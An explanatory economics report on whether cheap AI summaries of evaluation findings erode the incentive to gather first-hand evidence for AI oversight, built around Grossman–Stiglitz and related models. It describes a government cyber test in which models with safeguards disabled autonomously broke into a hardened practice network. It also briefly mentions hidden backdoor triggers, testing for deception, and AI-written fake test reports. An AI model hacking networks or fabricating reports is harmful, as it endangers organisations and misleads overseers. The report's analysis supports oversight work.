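# Will Cheap AI Aggregation Weaken the Incentive to Gather First-Hand Evidence for AI Oversight?

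## First-hand evidence about AI systems and the summaries made from it

AI oversight means checking whether AI systems are safe and whether the companies that build them do what they claim. Regulators, insurers, security agencies, company boards and large customers all do this work, but few of them test AI systems themselves. They rely on evidence that someone else gathered, often over months, and an AI system can now condense that evidence in about a minute for less than a dollar. If everyone can get the findings for free, the people who produce them may lose the reward for doing so, an argument that the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz put into mathematical form in 1980. Nobody appears to have measured directly whether this happens in AI oversight, and most of the relevant evidence comes from other fields, such as financial markets and news.

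*Primary evidence* is evidence that someone obtains first-hand by running a test, inspecting records, interviewing staff, or probing a system for faults. *Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its faults. Economists use the term *information acquisition* for spending money or time to learn something. *Aggregation* combines existing findings or judgments into a summary, score, forecast or answer, without new investigation. The *aggregator* may be a news site, a market price, a leaderboard of AI models or an AI system. For example, the University of Michigan's *Tech Tip* describes how Kagi News uses AI software to condense thousands of news feeds into one daily briefing that takes about five minutes to read. The briefing can be accurate and useful even if no one at Kagi has investigated the stories first-hand.

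Some of the primary evidence about AI systems comes from their developers. Much of the rest comes from *third-party evaluators*, outside organizations that test a developer's models or check its claims. An evaluator that a public body has licensed or designated for this work is an *independent verification organization* (IVO). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments use public information and publicly accessible products, which seldom show the conditions under which a developer ran its own tests or whether it held back bad results.

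### One finding, from the test to the reader

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is a government research organization that aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It has studied more than 30 of the most capable systems. On December 1, 2026, it published the results of its hardest hacking test so far in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, an isolated practice network, that imitates the computers of a fictional company doing sensitive research. According to the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the test was meant to find out whether a model can break in on its own when specialists have reviewed the security design and nobody has planted a way in.

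AISI asked three OpenAI models to take control of a protected part of the network, with no further guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The runs were cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At those medians, the 23 successful runs cost roughly $7,000 in total. The network cost much more, because AISI and the security firm SpecterOps needed five months to design, build and secure it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security authority, also reviewed the design. Five months' salary for one security engineer would be several times the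 cost of those runs.

That money paid for a finding the institute had not expected. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI range, a small, weakly defended network that AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Less than eight months later, two models beat a hardened network every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

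*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the conditions behind this result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. It also had no real users and none of the cloud services that most organizations rely on. A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

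Four days later the Swedish technology site Techkoll published an article on the test that was labelled "written by AI" and named a human reviewer. Techkoll's *Open AI:s GPT-6 Astra tog sig in i brittiskt testnätverk* (2026) links to AISI as its primary source and to a news article on The Decoder as its second, so it is partly a summary of a summary. Its opening paragraph accurately reports that the two models got into AISI's hardest simulated network without human help and that the network took five months to build, but it doesn't mention the safeguards.

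Suppose an official at a Swedish public agency reads no further than that paragraph. It is probably enough for deciding whether to bring forward a security upgrade, but it could mislead the official about whether staff may use the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, because AISI warned that its results do not describe models with their safeguards on. *Informativeness*, the economists' word for how much can be learned about the true state of affairs from a price or a summary, thus depends partly on what the reader has to decide. The NCSC did not need a summary, because it had helped to review the test network. Within a day of the report, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) called on organizations to respond.

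Human editors also leave out the conditions under which a result was obtained. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported twelve runs of one test as twelve tests and got the institute's name wrong. The headline of Benchmark.pl's *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026) translates roughly as "ChatGPT broke British security in five hours. Experts spent months building it." It doesn't mention a simulation, and five hours was the time of the fastest run, about a third of the median. A careful AI summary would improve on either, which is one reason not to assume that AI aggregation leaves officials worse informed.

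### Public goods, free riding and appropriability

AISI's report is what economists call a public good, because one reader's use of it leaves just as much for others, and once it is on the web, AISI cannot exclude people who have not paid. The Swedish agency learned from five months of work without contributing to it or sharing its cost, which economists call *free riding*. The term is not a criticism here, since AISI exists to inform and published the report for anyone to read.

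The difficulty starts when the producer needs income from the finding. *Appropriability* is the share of a finding's value that its producer can collect. AISI collects almost nothing from readers, but the British state funds it, and other evaluators have other sources of money. A hypothetical private firm without such funding spends $200,000 on building and running a test, and 100 companies would each gain $5,000 from knowing the result. The finding is worth $500,000 in total, so the test is worth doing, although no company would pay for it alone. If 50 companies subscribe at $5,000 each, the firm collects $250,000, half the value, and makes a profit. If a free AI summary then reports the main result and 20 subscribers cancel, revenue falls to $150,000, which is less than the test cost. The firm does not build the next test, even though the companies would still gain two and a half times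 what it costs.

This is *crowding out*, a fall in one activity because another has made it less rewarding. In the example, the firm's revenue falls below its costs once it loses just over a fifth of its subscribers. Those who cancelled acted reasonably, since each got nearly the same information for less money.

Producers can also benefit in ways other than sales. A good test earns them a reputation, which brings contracts, grants and attention from ministers, but only if readers know who did the work. Techkoll's article names AISI and links to it, so AISI kept much of this benefit. A chatbot's answer that gave the result without naming the source would remove it too.

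AI aggregation is less likely to weaken the incentive to gather evidence about AI systems when that evidence is kept confidential. Brundage and colleagues advocate audits in which outside experts get confidential access to training processes, internal records and staff. Company boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public might get a summarized or redacted version. An AI aggregator without access to the full report cannot reproduce it, so the auditor's fee is safer, but outsiders who doubt the public version cannot check it against the full one.

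### Cheaper summaries, cheaper investigation, cheaper fabrication

People who call AI "cheap" may have any of three things in mind, and they push primary evidence in different directions.

The first is cheaper summaries. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) records that in November 2026 OpenAI charged $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $40 per million of output for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $2 and $10 for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. A technical report of 30,000 words is about 40,000 tokens, so reducing it to 500 words costs roughly 35 cents with Astra and 9 cents with Sol, plus the charge for any intermediate reasoning. The imaginary testing firm could lose its subscribers to summaries this cheap, because they lower the price of using a finding without making it any cheaper to produce.

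Cheaper investigation strengthens the incentive to gather first-hand evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra got into Zero Energy at $168 for a median run, and a red team could use the same ability on a client's network with the client's permission. The median cost of a success fell by about 60% from GPT-6 Astra to its successor. When a test costs less, a smaller reward justifies running it, so the supply of primary evidence could grow even while free summaries reduce the income from it. The savings so far are uneven, since the models made the Zero Energy runs cheap but people still spent five months on the network in which the runs took place.

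A language model can also write a convincing account of a test that nobody ran, or a report of a fault that does not exist, for about the price of a summary. Websites that rely on contributions from users already face a similar problem. Tech Edition's *Digg returns with a new focus on AI news aggregation* describes how spam networks, automated accounts and AI-generated content have made moderation harder and more expensive. Fabricated reports would harm AI oversight in two ways, though this is an inference and not a measurement. Readers who cannot tell a real test report from an invented one would pay less for either. Invented reports would also use up *checking capacity*, the skilled time available to establish whether a reported finding is true, leaving less for real ones.

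The same model can do all three jobs. Forecasts that AI will greatly reduce or greatly increase investigation are usually based on only one of them.

### How reliable AI answers are

A summary can take the place of its source only for a reader who trusts it, so the error rate of AI answers bears on whether anyone still visits, cites or pays the investigator. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, publishes a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, made up of hard factual questions that models answer from memory. Artificial Analysis deducts points for a wrong answer and none for declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model failed to get right, and gives the share of those on which it offered a wrong answer when it could have declined:

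hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) put the rate at 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November the firm put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The lowest rates on the September list were 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, and 12%, for G9v3-3B. A low rate does not show that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would score zero.

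Accuracy, a separate measure, has improved. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models gave right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones. By September 2026, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly.

These percentages don't measure how often summaries are wrong. A model summarizing AISI's report can work from the text, which is much easier than recalling an obscure fact, so it should make fewer mistakes. Developers also report far lower rates for their own models. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement and found that the company first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, on a different measure from Artificial Analysis's, and changed it to 2% within hours of the launch. OpenAI said the changes were fixes to let users compare models properly,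 but it kept changing the hallucination figure afterwards. A summary made from the page while it showed 2% would have left out the 4.2%, which came to light because Fortune checked the earlier versions.

How a model responds when it can't answer correctly may matter as much to investigators as how often it is right. Suppose two models each answer 65 of 100 questions correctly, and the hallucination rate is the share of the other 35 that a model answers wrongly instead of declining. At a rate of 59%, the first model gives about 21 wrong answers and declines about 14 times. At 12%, the second gives about 4 wrong answers and declines about 31 times. Each refusal gives users a reason to look elsewhere, perhaps in the original report, so users of the second model would turn to the sources more than twice as often. Many users who get a wrong answer will look no further, because it looks like a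 correct one.

Higher accuracy also removes the reason to check. Officials who have caught an AI system in several errors will open the original reports, but they will probably stop after a year of accurate summaries, and producers who depend on readers will lose them too. Better aggregation can therefore leave readers better informed this year while weakening the incentive to gather evidence for next year. How far officials check AI summaries against the original reports is an empirical question that the benchmark figures cannot settle.

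### The question in two parts

The worry about cheap AI aggregation contains two claims. The first is that it leads to less primary evidence, or worse evidence, than there would otherwise have been. The second is that overseers end up worse informed as a result. The first claim can be true even if the second is false.

A crude calculation shows how an overseer could learn more even if investigators produce less. If investigators produce *n* findings a year and an overseer takes in a share *s* of them, the overseer learns *s* × *n* findings. Suppose investigators produce 10 findings and the overseer has time to read 2. AI summaries then let the overseer take in 90% of all findings, but crowding out cuts production to 6. The overseer now learns 5.4 findings a year instead of 2. With these invented numbers, the overseer would learn less than before only if production fell below about 2.2 findings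 a year, a drop of more than three quarters.

The calculation treats all findings as alike, but some take much longer to produce than others. Running an old benchmark on a new model takes an afternoon, while building Zero Energy took five months. If income from readers shrinks, the slower work will probably be cut first, and the number of findings could rise even as surprising ones disappear. A summary that omits the condition about safeguards also conveys only part of the finding, so *s* overstates what the reader has learned.

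Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change their models and the software around them. From a perfect summary of everything AISI had published by the end of April 2026, a regulator would have learned that a model beat a weakly defended network three times in ten. The regulator could not have learned what would happen to a hardened network in November, when AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

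## The Grossman–Stiglitz result on costly and free information

Evidence stays up to date only if someone has a reason to pay for the next investigation. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz worked out when anyone would have such a reason. In their model, the aggregator is a market price. Traders who have studied an asset buy it when it looks cheap and sell it when it looks expensive. Their trades move the price, so everyone else can use the price to infer part of what those traders learned, without paying for the research.

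Grossman and Stiglitz argued against the efficient markets hypothesis, the view that, in the economist Eugene Fama's words, "at any time prices fully reflect all available information." If that were true, a trader who spent money on research would earn nothing back, so nobody would do the research. Their model is about financial markets, so anything it implies about AI oversight is by analogy.

### The set-up

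Traders divide their money between a safe asset and a risky one. Each unit of the risky asset will pay

u = θ + ε

Here θ (theta) is the part of the payoff that a trader can learn in advance by paying a cost *c*, and ε (epsilon) is the part that nobody can learn. For a share in an AI company, θ might reflect a fault in its new model that a test would uncover, and ε everything else that will affect its profits. The two parts vary independently, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The variance of each part, written Var, measures how widely it spreads and is the square of its standard deviation.

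All traders start out alike. A share λ (lambda) of them pay *c* and learn θ exactly, while the rest see only the price *P*. The traders who don't pay know from long experience how prices relate to payoffs, and they infer as much as they can from *P*.

Uninformed traders can't infer everything from the price because the supply of the asset per trader, *x*, varies randomly and no trader observes it. In practice, supply can vary because people sometimes have to sell when they need cash, whatever the asset is worth, as Balvers (2001) points out in *Information and Asset Pricing*, a set of lecture notes that derives the model step by step. A high price may therefore reflect good news about θ or just a shortage of sellers. Economists call this random variation in supply "noise".

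Traders also dislike risk. Grossman and Stiglitz measure a trader's satisfaction with final wealth *W* as −exp(−aW), where exp is the exponential function and *a* is the trader's risk aversion. A trader with a higher *a* would give up more money to avoid a gamble. Economists call this form constant absolute risk aversion because a rich trader and a poor one with the same *a* put the same amount into the risky asset.

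### From the traders' choices to the equilibrium condition

To keep the formulas short, suppose the safe asset returns exactly what a trader put in. Each trader then buys an amount equal to the expected gain per unit, divided by risk aversion times the remaining variance:

informed demand = (θ − P) / (a × Var(ε))

uninformed demand = (E(u | P) − P) / (a × Var(u | P))

E(u | P) is the payoff that a trader expects after seeing the price, and Var(u | P) is the variance that remains after seeing it. The price settles where demand equals supply:

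λ × informed demand + (1 − λ) × uninformed demand = x

The uninformed traders' demand depends only on the price, so anyone who sees the price can work it out. Moving everything that depends on the price to one side leaves the quantity that a price reader can calculate:

θ − (a × Var(ε) / λ) × x

This is θ plus noise from the unseen supply. The noise shrinks as λ grows, because the combined trades of many informed traders outweigh the random variation in supply. Informativeness, written ρ², is the squared correlation between the price and θ. It is 0 if the price reveals nothing about θ and 1 if it reveals θ exactly.

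Traders decide whether to pay by comparing the two positions. At a given price, an informed trader with starting wealth *W₀* can expect satisfaction of

−exp(−a(W₀ − c) − (θ − P)² / (2 × Var(ε)))

A trader deciding whether to pay doesn't know θ yet, so this has to be averaged over all the values of θ that the price leaves possible. Dividing the average by the expected satisfaction of an uninformed trader cancels most of the terms and leaves

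exp(ac) × √(Var(ε) / Var(u | P))

Both satisfactions are negative numbers, so a ratio above 1 means that the informed traders are worse off. If it is above 1, some of them stop paying, and if it is below 1, more traders start. They stop switching when the ratio equals 1. Since Var(ε) is also the variance that remains for someone who knows θ, squaring gives the equilibrium condition:

exp(2ac) = Var(u | P) / Var(u | θ)

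The left side is the cost of investigating, adjusted for risk aversion. The right side is the ratio of the variance a price reader faces to the variance an investigator faces. If investigating is cheap, the two groups must be almost equally well informed, because otherwise more traders would pay to investigate.

The price removes a share ρ² of the variance of θ, so a price reader still faces Var(ε) + (1 − ρ²) × Var(θ). Let *n* = Var(θ) / Var(ε), the ratio of what traders can learn to what they cannot. Dividing through by Var(ε) turns the condition into exp(2ac) = 1 + n(1 − ρ²), or

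1 − ρ² = (exp(2ac) − 1) / n

The left side is now the share of the learnable variation that the price does not reveal. It depends on cost, risk aversion and *n*, but not on the noise or the number of informed traders. The formula holds whenever some traders pay for information and others don't.

### A worked example

Suppose *a* = 1 and θ and ε each have a variance of 1, so *n* = 1. If learning θ costs $100 and money is measured in thousands of dollars, then *c* = 0.1 and exp(0.2) is about 1.22. A trader who knew nothing would face a variance of 2, a price reader faces about 1.22, and an investigator faces 1. Reading the price therefore removes about 0.78 of the 1 unit of variance that investigation could remove, so informativeness is about 0.78.

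The share of traders who pay follows from the definition of informativeness. With these values it is

λ = standard deviation of supply × √(ρ² / (1 − ρ²))

If the standard deviation of supply is 0.4 units per trader, the share is 0.4 × 1.875, or 75%. The table shows how the share and the total spending in a market of 1,000 traders change when the noise halves and then the cost halves too.

| Cost of learning θ | Noise (standard deviation of supply) | Share who pay | Informativeness | Total spending |
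|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.4 | 75% | 0.78 | $75,000 |
| $100 | 0.2 | 37.5% | 0.78 | $37,500 |
| $50 | 0.2 | 58% | 0.89 | $29,000 |

Halving the noise halves the number of investigators but leaves the price exactly as informative as before. With less noise, the price initially reveals more, so some traders stop paying to investigate. Each one who stops makes the price slightly less informative, and this continues until a price reader again faces 1.22 times an investigator's variance. At a noise level of 0.01, only 19 of the 1,000 traders would pay, and informativeness would still be 0.78.

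Halving the cost brings investigators back and makes the price more informative, even though total spending falls. If investigating cost $50 at the original noise level of 0.4, every trader would pay, and informativeness would be about 0.86. Above a cost of about $347, nobody would pay, even if no one else had investigated and the price carried no information.

A better test can also reduce the number of investigators. Suppose a new method lets traders learn more of the payoff, so that θ has a variance of 1.5 and ε only 0.5. At the original cost and noise, informativeness rises to about 0.93, while the share of traders who pay falls from 75% to 58%. Investigators know more than before, but they trade on it more aggressively and so reveal more of it through the price. Grossman and Stiglitz show that the effect can go either way, and that when *n* is small, an improvement leads more traders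 to pay.

The number of investigators is therefore a poor measure of how much people know. If AI aggregation acts like a reduction in noise, by making existing findings easier to read, then in this model half the investigators could leave without any loss of knowledge. If AI also makes investigation cheaper, knowledge increases whether the number of investigators rises or falls.

### What happens when the price reveals everything

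The paper's best-known result concerns a market with no noise, where every trader knows the supply of the asset. Any change in the price must then come from informed trades, so every trader can infer θ exactly from the price, however few have paid to learn it. In the example, an informed trader has spent $100 but knows nothing that the others don't. Every informed trader therefore has the same reason to stop paying.

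If they all stop paying, the price contains no information about θ. A price reader then faces twice the variance of an investigator, so a single trader would gain by spending $100 to learn θ. There is therefore no equilibrium, whether some traders pay or none do. Grossman and Stiglitz prove that, with no noise, this happens whenever exp(ac) is less than √(1 + n), which in the example means a cost below $347. At a higher cost, there is an equilibrium in which nobody is informed.

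The argument assumes that each trader ignores their own effect on the price. In a market with no noise, an informed trader expects the price to stay just as revealing after they stop paying for information. This assumption is reasonable for one trader among thousands, but not for the only laboratory that tests a certain kind of AI system. Its managers know that if they don't run the test, there will be no results to summarize.

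As the noise shrinks towards zero, the traders' beliefs become almost identical, so they have less reason to trade. Because running a market costs money, Grossman and Stiglitz expect it to close for lack of trade while the model still has an equilibrium.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, explain why private information is worth so little when nobody has any other reason to trade. They imagine a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the season. If everyone has already made all the trades that suited them, the only reason to trade is a belief that the other side is wrong. A rational counterparty knows this too, and takes the offer as a sign that the trade is bad. Milgrom and Stokey prove that no trade takes place under these conditions, as long as all traders agree on how to interpret the information. The noise in the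 1980 model avoids this result, because a counterparty can't tell a well-informed buyer from a shortage of sellers.

Economists have since found ways to keep investigation worthwhile without noise. In *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Vives, 2014), the asset is worth something different to each trader. For example, a bank bidding for cash at a central bank's auction considers what it could earn by lending the cash on, which is similar for every bank, and its own need for cash, which isn't. Its research covers both. The price reveals only the common part, so the bank still has a reason to pay for research as long as the banks' valuations are not too similar.

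Breugem (2026), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise*, traces the problem to the assumption about risk aversion, proving that constant absolute risk aversion is the only form under which the price reveals all the traders' information when there is no noise. Under other forms, trading loses some of this information when it combines the traders' beliefs, so investigation keeps some value. In numerical solutions with three groups of traders, private information had value at every level of risk aversion that Breugem tried outside that special case.

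Vives's answer applies to AI oversight more easily than Breugem's. An insurer that wants to know how often a model misreads the insurer's claim forms will not find this in a summary of someone else's test, so it still has a reason to run its own. In Breugem's answer, information is lost because of the way trades set a price. A written summary doesn't combine trades, and it can repeat a published finding in full.

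### When fewer investigators do mean less knowledge

The model's reassuring result, that half the investigators can leave without any loss, rests on several assumptions that may not hold outside it.

Every informed trader in the model learns the same fact, so when 375 of the 750 investigators stop paying, the other 375 still know θ. Teams that test AI systems, however, often look for different things, such as hacking ability, bias or a tendency to deceive. If the only team working on deception closes, the other teams do not have its findings, so no summary can include them.

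Fixed costs are another difficulty. Traders in the model pay *c* individually, so the number who pay can adjust smoothly to any level. At a noise level of 0.01, a market of 40 traders would need fewer than one investigator, which is impossible. The AI Security Institute could not have learned half as much by building half of its Zero Energy network. When an investigation is all or nothing, a small fall in the reward can end it, as happened to the hypothetical testing firm.

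Who pays for a finding also changes when it costs a lot to produce and almost nothing to copy. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) cites Veldkamp (2006) on such increasing returns in the production of information, which lead many people to share the same information. Balvers considers what would happen in the 1980 model if informed traders could resell what they know. Reselling costs nothing, so competition would push the resale price down to zero. Either nobody would pay *c* in the first place, or a single trader would pay it and sell the finding as a monopolist. An AI system that repeats evaluators' findings for a few cents is more like this resale market than like the market price in the model.

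The adjustment described above works only if some noise remains. In that case, the price reveals a little less of θ each time a trader stops paying for information, so the reward for paying recovers and informativeness stays the same. A complete and accurate summary of a public report leaves nothing out, so the reward for producing the next report does not recover as producers leave. AI summaries are not yet that complete, since the Swedish article left out AISI's condition about safeguards.

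Finally, some findings benefit people who never trade, read or pay. In the model, traders stop investigating when one more investigation is no longer worth its cost to the person paying for it. Grossman and Stiglitz write that they "have said nothing regarding the social benefits of information." If a test prevents a cyberattack on a hospital, most of the benefit goes to patients who have never heard of the evaluator. Informativeness of 0.78 might suit the traders but be far too low for everyone else. Balvers concludes that the model's market invests too little in information because investigators ignore the benefit to those who learn from the price.

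### Hirshleifer's objection: too much investigation

Private rewards can also lead to too much investigation, as Hirshleifer argued in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). Economists at the time mostly argued that inventors and researchers do too little, because others benefit from their work without paying. Hirshleifer replied that people who learn something first can also profit at the expense of those who don't know it yet, and that this profit may be unrelated to any benefit to society.

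The main example is a community whose members own claims to next year's corn. Each person will receive 200 units if one kind of weather comes and 80 if the other does, and can trade these claims beforehand. Someone who secretly learns that the first kind is certain can sell their claims on the second, which they know are worthless, for 40 units of present corn. They can use that corn to buy 133 more claims on the first kind and end up with 333 units instead of 200. If everyone learns this at once, nobody will sell claims on the first kind at the old price, and each person still ends up with 200. An individual would therefore pay a lot to learn the weather secretly, but the community should pay nothing for the knowledge because it doesn't increase the amount of corn.

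The conclusion changes if people can act on the information in other ways. When Hirshleifer lets the community choose what to produce, public knowledge of the weather helps everyone plant the right crops. But the private gain from knowing first is much larger than the gain from better planting, so people may still spend too much on finding out.

Disagreement makes this worse. Hirshleifer describes a horse race that costs $100 to run, where knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. An owner who is sure of winning expects to make $90 from bets, which is not enough to pay for the race. But two owners who are each sure of winning expect to make $180 between them, so they run it. At least one of them must be wrong, and society loses $95.

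The same market can encourage both too much and too little investment in information. Hirshleifer doesn't conclude whether inventors do too much or too little, because their speculative profit has no fixed relation to the benefit of the invention. Stiglitz, in *The Revolution of Information Economics*, a paper presented in 2016, describes information as a public good, which suggests that too little is produced, but adds that private returns often exceed social ones. For example, workers who can prove they are more able get a raise at their colleagues' expense. Kurlat (2019), in *The Social Value of Financial Expertise*, estimated the difference between private and social returns for the banks that bring risky corporate bonds to market. A further investment in expertise that was worth $1 to the trader who made it was worth only 16 cents to society.

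Milgrom and Stokey dispute that private information yields a speculative profit. Hirshleifer assumed that one informed person is too small to affect prices, but they reply that rational traders would infer that person's information from the offer to trade. Their proof requires that nobody has any other reason to trade, which is rarely true in a real market. Kurlat's measurement suggests that the private gains can be large.

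Traders in the 1980 model waste money by buying the same information. In the first row of the table, 750 traders each pay $100 to learn the same θ. When the noise halves, 375 of them stop, and together they save $37,500 without any loss of information to the market. Crowding out could also reduce waste in AI oversight. If twenty banks each test the same chatbot for the same fault, a shared summary of one good test could replace the other nineteen tests.

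However, repeating a test is wasteful only if the first result is certain to be right. Traders in the model learn θ without error, while people who test AI systems make mistakes. A second laboratory might catch an error like the one in Zero Energy's setup. If an AI summary persuades nineteen banks not to test the chatbot, there are nineteen fewer chances to catch a mistake by the first bank.

Hirshleifer's distinction between *foreknowledge* and *discovery* helps identify which investigations society could lose without much harm. Foreknowledge is knowing early what everyone will soon know anyway, such as tomorrow's weather. Discovery is uncovering something that would stay hidden unless someone looked for it. Learning a score that a developer will publish next week is foreknowledge. Finding a hidden instruction that makes a model misbehave when a certain phrase appears in its input is discovery,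 at least until the instruction causes harm. Hirshleifer warned that people can overspend on discovery too, but a hidden instruction that nobody looks for stays in the model, whereas little is lost if nobody gets the score a week early.

### How an AI auditor's position differs from a trader's

The 1980 model explains why traders gather information, but AI auditors investigate for different reasons. Grossman and Stiglitz state that informed traders can earn a return only by taking better positions in the market than uninformed traders. An auditor who finds a dangerous fault in an AI model usually has no position to take. A government institute doesn't bet against the companies it tests. A private auditor with confidential access would risk breaking the law by trading on what it found, because US law, as Balvers notes, prohibits trading on material nonpublic information.

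An auditor earns fees or grants rather than trading profits, so cheap summaries affect the incentive to investigate differently. A fee agreed in advance doesn't fall when an AI system later summarizes the report, so the auditor has less to fear from free riding than a trader does. But the next client may decide that a summary of the last report is good enough and not pay for a new audit. A grant depends on what the funder values, which might be readers, influence on policy or scientific quality.

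Fees and grants also lack the mechanism that kept informativeness steady in the worked example. When traders stop investigating, prices become less accurate, and those who still investigate earn more, which draws others back. If one of two teams that test for deception closes, the other does not automatically earn more. Its fee rises only if clients notice that less evidence is available and are willing to pay more. Clients who read fluent summaries may not notice, because a summary of one study can look much like a summary of five.

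Auditing also differs from the model in who has access. In the model, any trader who pays *c* learns θ, but an auditor who wants to examine a developer's training records or unreleased models needs the developer's permission, and the developer may not want the fault found. For an outside team without permission, *c* is in effect infinite, and cheaper AI does not reduce it. Public products are closer to the model because anyone can pay to test them, but published findings about them are also the easiest for an AI system to summarize.

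A trader wants to keep θ secret and reveals it only through the price, where noise from random supply partly hides it and determines how much others can learn. In an audit, the auditor and the client decide how much others can learn. They can publish a report that states the finding plainly, or keep it between themselves and reveal almost nothing to outsiders.

Traders don't have to convince anyone either. When the asset pays out at the end of the period, a trader who was wrong about θ loses money. Information for sale is harder to trust because, as Hirshleifer pointed out, anyone could claim to have it. If an auditor warns that a model might help someone build a weapon and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the warning was mistaken or people acted on it in time. An auditor who invents a finding might still collect the fee. Clients therefore have a reason to pay more to auditors they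 already trust, which makes it harder for a new auditor with a real finding to earn back what the investigation cost.

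## Two models of AI as an information intermediary

Two recent papers replace the market price in Grossman and Stiglitz's model with an AI system that passes information from the people who gather it to the people who use it. *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) studies AI that draws readers away from news producers; this report calls it the *audience model*. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies AI that gives such good personal advice that people stop learning for themselves; this is the *learning model*. Neither paper is about AI oversight, and their examples come from journalism, medicine, software and investing, so they apply to audits only by analogy.

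### Producers who depend on visits

The audience model starts from how newspapers have long paid for reporting. Articles attract readers, and advertisers pay to reach them. When an AI system answers questions from the articles, some readers use it instead of the newspaper, which still pays for the reporting but earns less from it. Stiglitz told Fortune (2026) that the paper extends the 1980 argument to AI.

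The letter λ, which stood for the share of informed traders in the 1980 model, now stands for the share of readers' time that goes to the intermediary. Producers earn money only from the remaining 1 − λ. They add an amount *I* of true information in each period to a stock *Q*, which goes out of date at a rate δ (delta):

change in Q = I − δQ

Producers publish until one more story would cost as much as it earns. Its earnings depend on how much time readers spend with producers, and on how many other stories compete for that time. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet show that producers therefore publish

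I = ((1 − λ) × v / c)^(1 / (ε − σ))

where *v* is the value of new information to readers and *c* is the cost of producing it. The exponent depends on how steeply costs rise as producers publish more (ε) and how much extra time readers give to extra news (σ).

Both *v* and *c* change with the stock. Finding anything out is very expensive when society knows almost nothing, because reporters have no earlier work to build on, but one more finding adds little when society already knows a great deal. The ratio *v*/*c* therefore rises at first and then falls as the stock grows. In the case Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet focus on, this gives three steady states, levels at which new information exactly replaces what goes out of date. One is zero, and another is a high level to which the stock returns after a small disturbance. The third is a tipping point between them, below which the stock shrinks to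 zero.

To draw their graphs, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet choose δ = 0.75, an exponent of 1 and *v*/*c* = Q³ × exp(−0.6Q). A steady state above zero must then satisfy

(1 − λ) × Q² × exp(−0.6Q) = 0.75

Solving this for different values of λ gives the following results.

| Share of readers' time kept by the intermediary (λ) | Lasting stock of information | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
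| 0.2 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.51 | 0 | none |

A higher λ always lowers the stock. When λ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, producers lose a quarter of their readers' time, but the stock falls by only about a fifth. Scarcer information makes each new finding worth more relative to its cost, which restores some of the lost production. A similar effect kept informativeness steady in the 1980 model. Here the recovery stops once the stock falls below 5, because the lack of earlier work to build on then matters more than scarcity. Raising λ from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the stock by 1.5 units, more than the increase from 0.2 to 0.4 did. Just above λ = 0.50, the high steady state disappears and the stock falls to zero.

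The system also becomes fragile before that point. To cause a collapse, a temporary shock would have to destroy three quarters of the stock at λ = 0.2, but only a tenth at λ = 0.5.

Faster ageing has a similar effect. With λ at 0.2, the stock collapses if δ rises from 0.75 to just over 1.2. Evidence about AI systems can go out of date within weeks, so if the model applied to it, a collapse would take a smaller loss of readers than in a field where findings last for decades.

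None of these numbers comes from data. In a published comment, *Discussion of “The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem”*, Li (2025) asks for a threshold that separates the cases where AI increases information from those where it reduces it, and for at least a rough calibration. The value 0.50 is a threshold for λ, but only for the numbers used to draw the graphs.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet also treat λ as given, although AI companies can influence it. They suggest that a monopolist might leave producers enough readers to survive, because it will need their information later. Competing AI companies might each take as many readers as they can, since none would bear all the losses from the collapse.

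### Better transmission can help or harm

AI also makes information easier to find and understand. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet represent this by γ (gamma), the efficiency with which information reaches people, and measure what a typical person can draw on as γQ, or *usable information*. A higher γ reduces producers' reward for finding news, because news that spreads faster is worth less to whoever has it first. But it also lowers their costs, because they use the better tools too.

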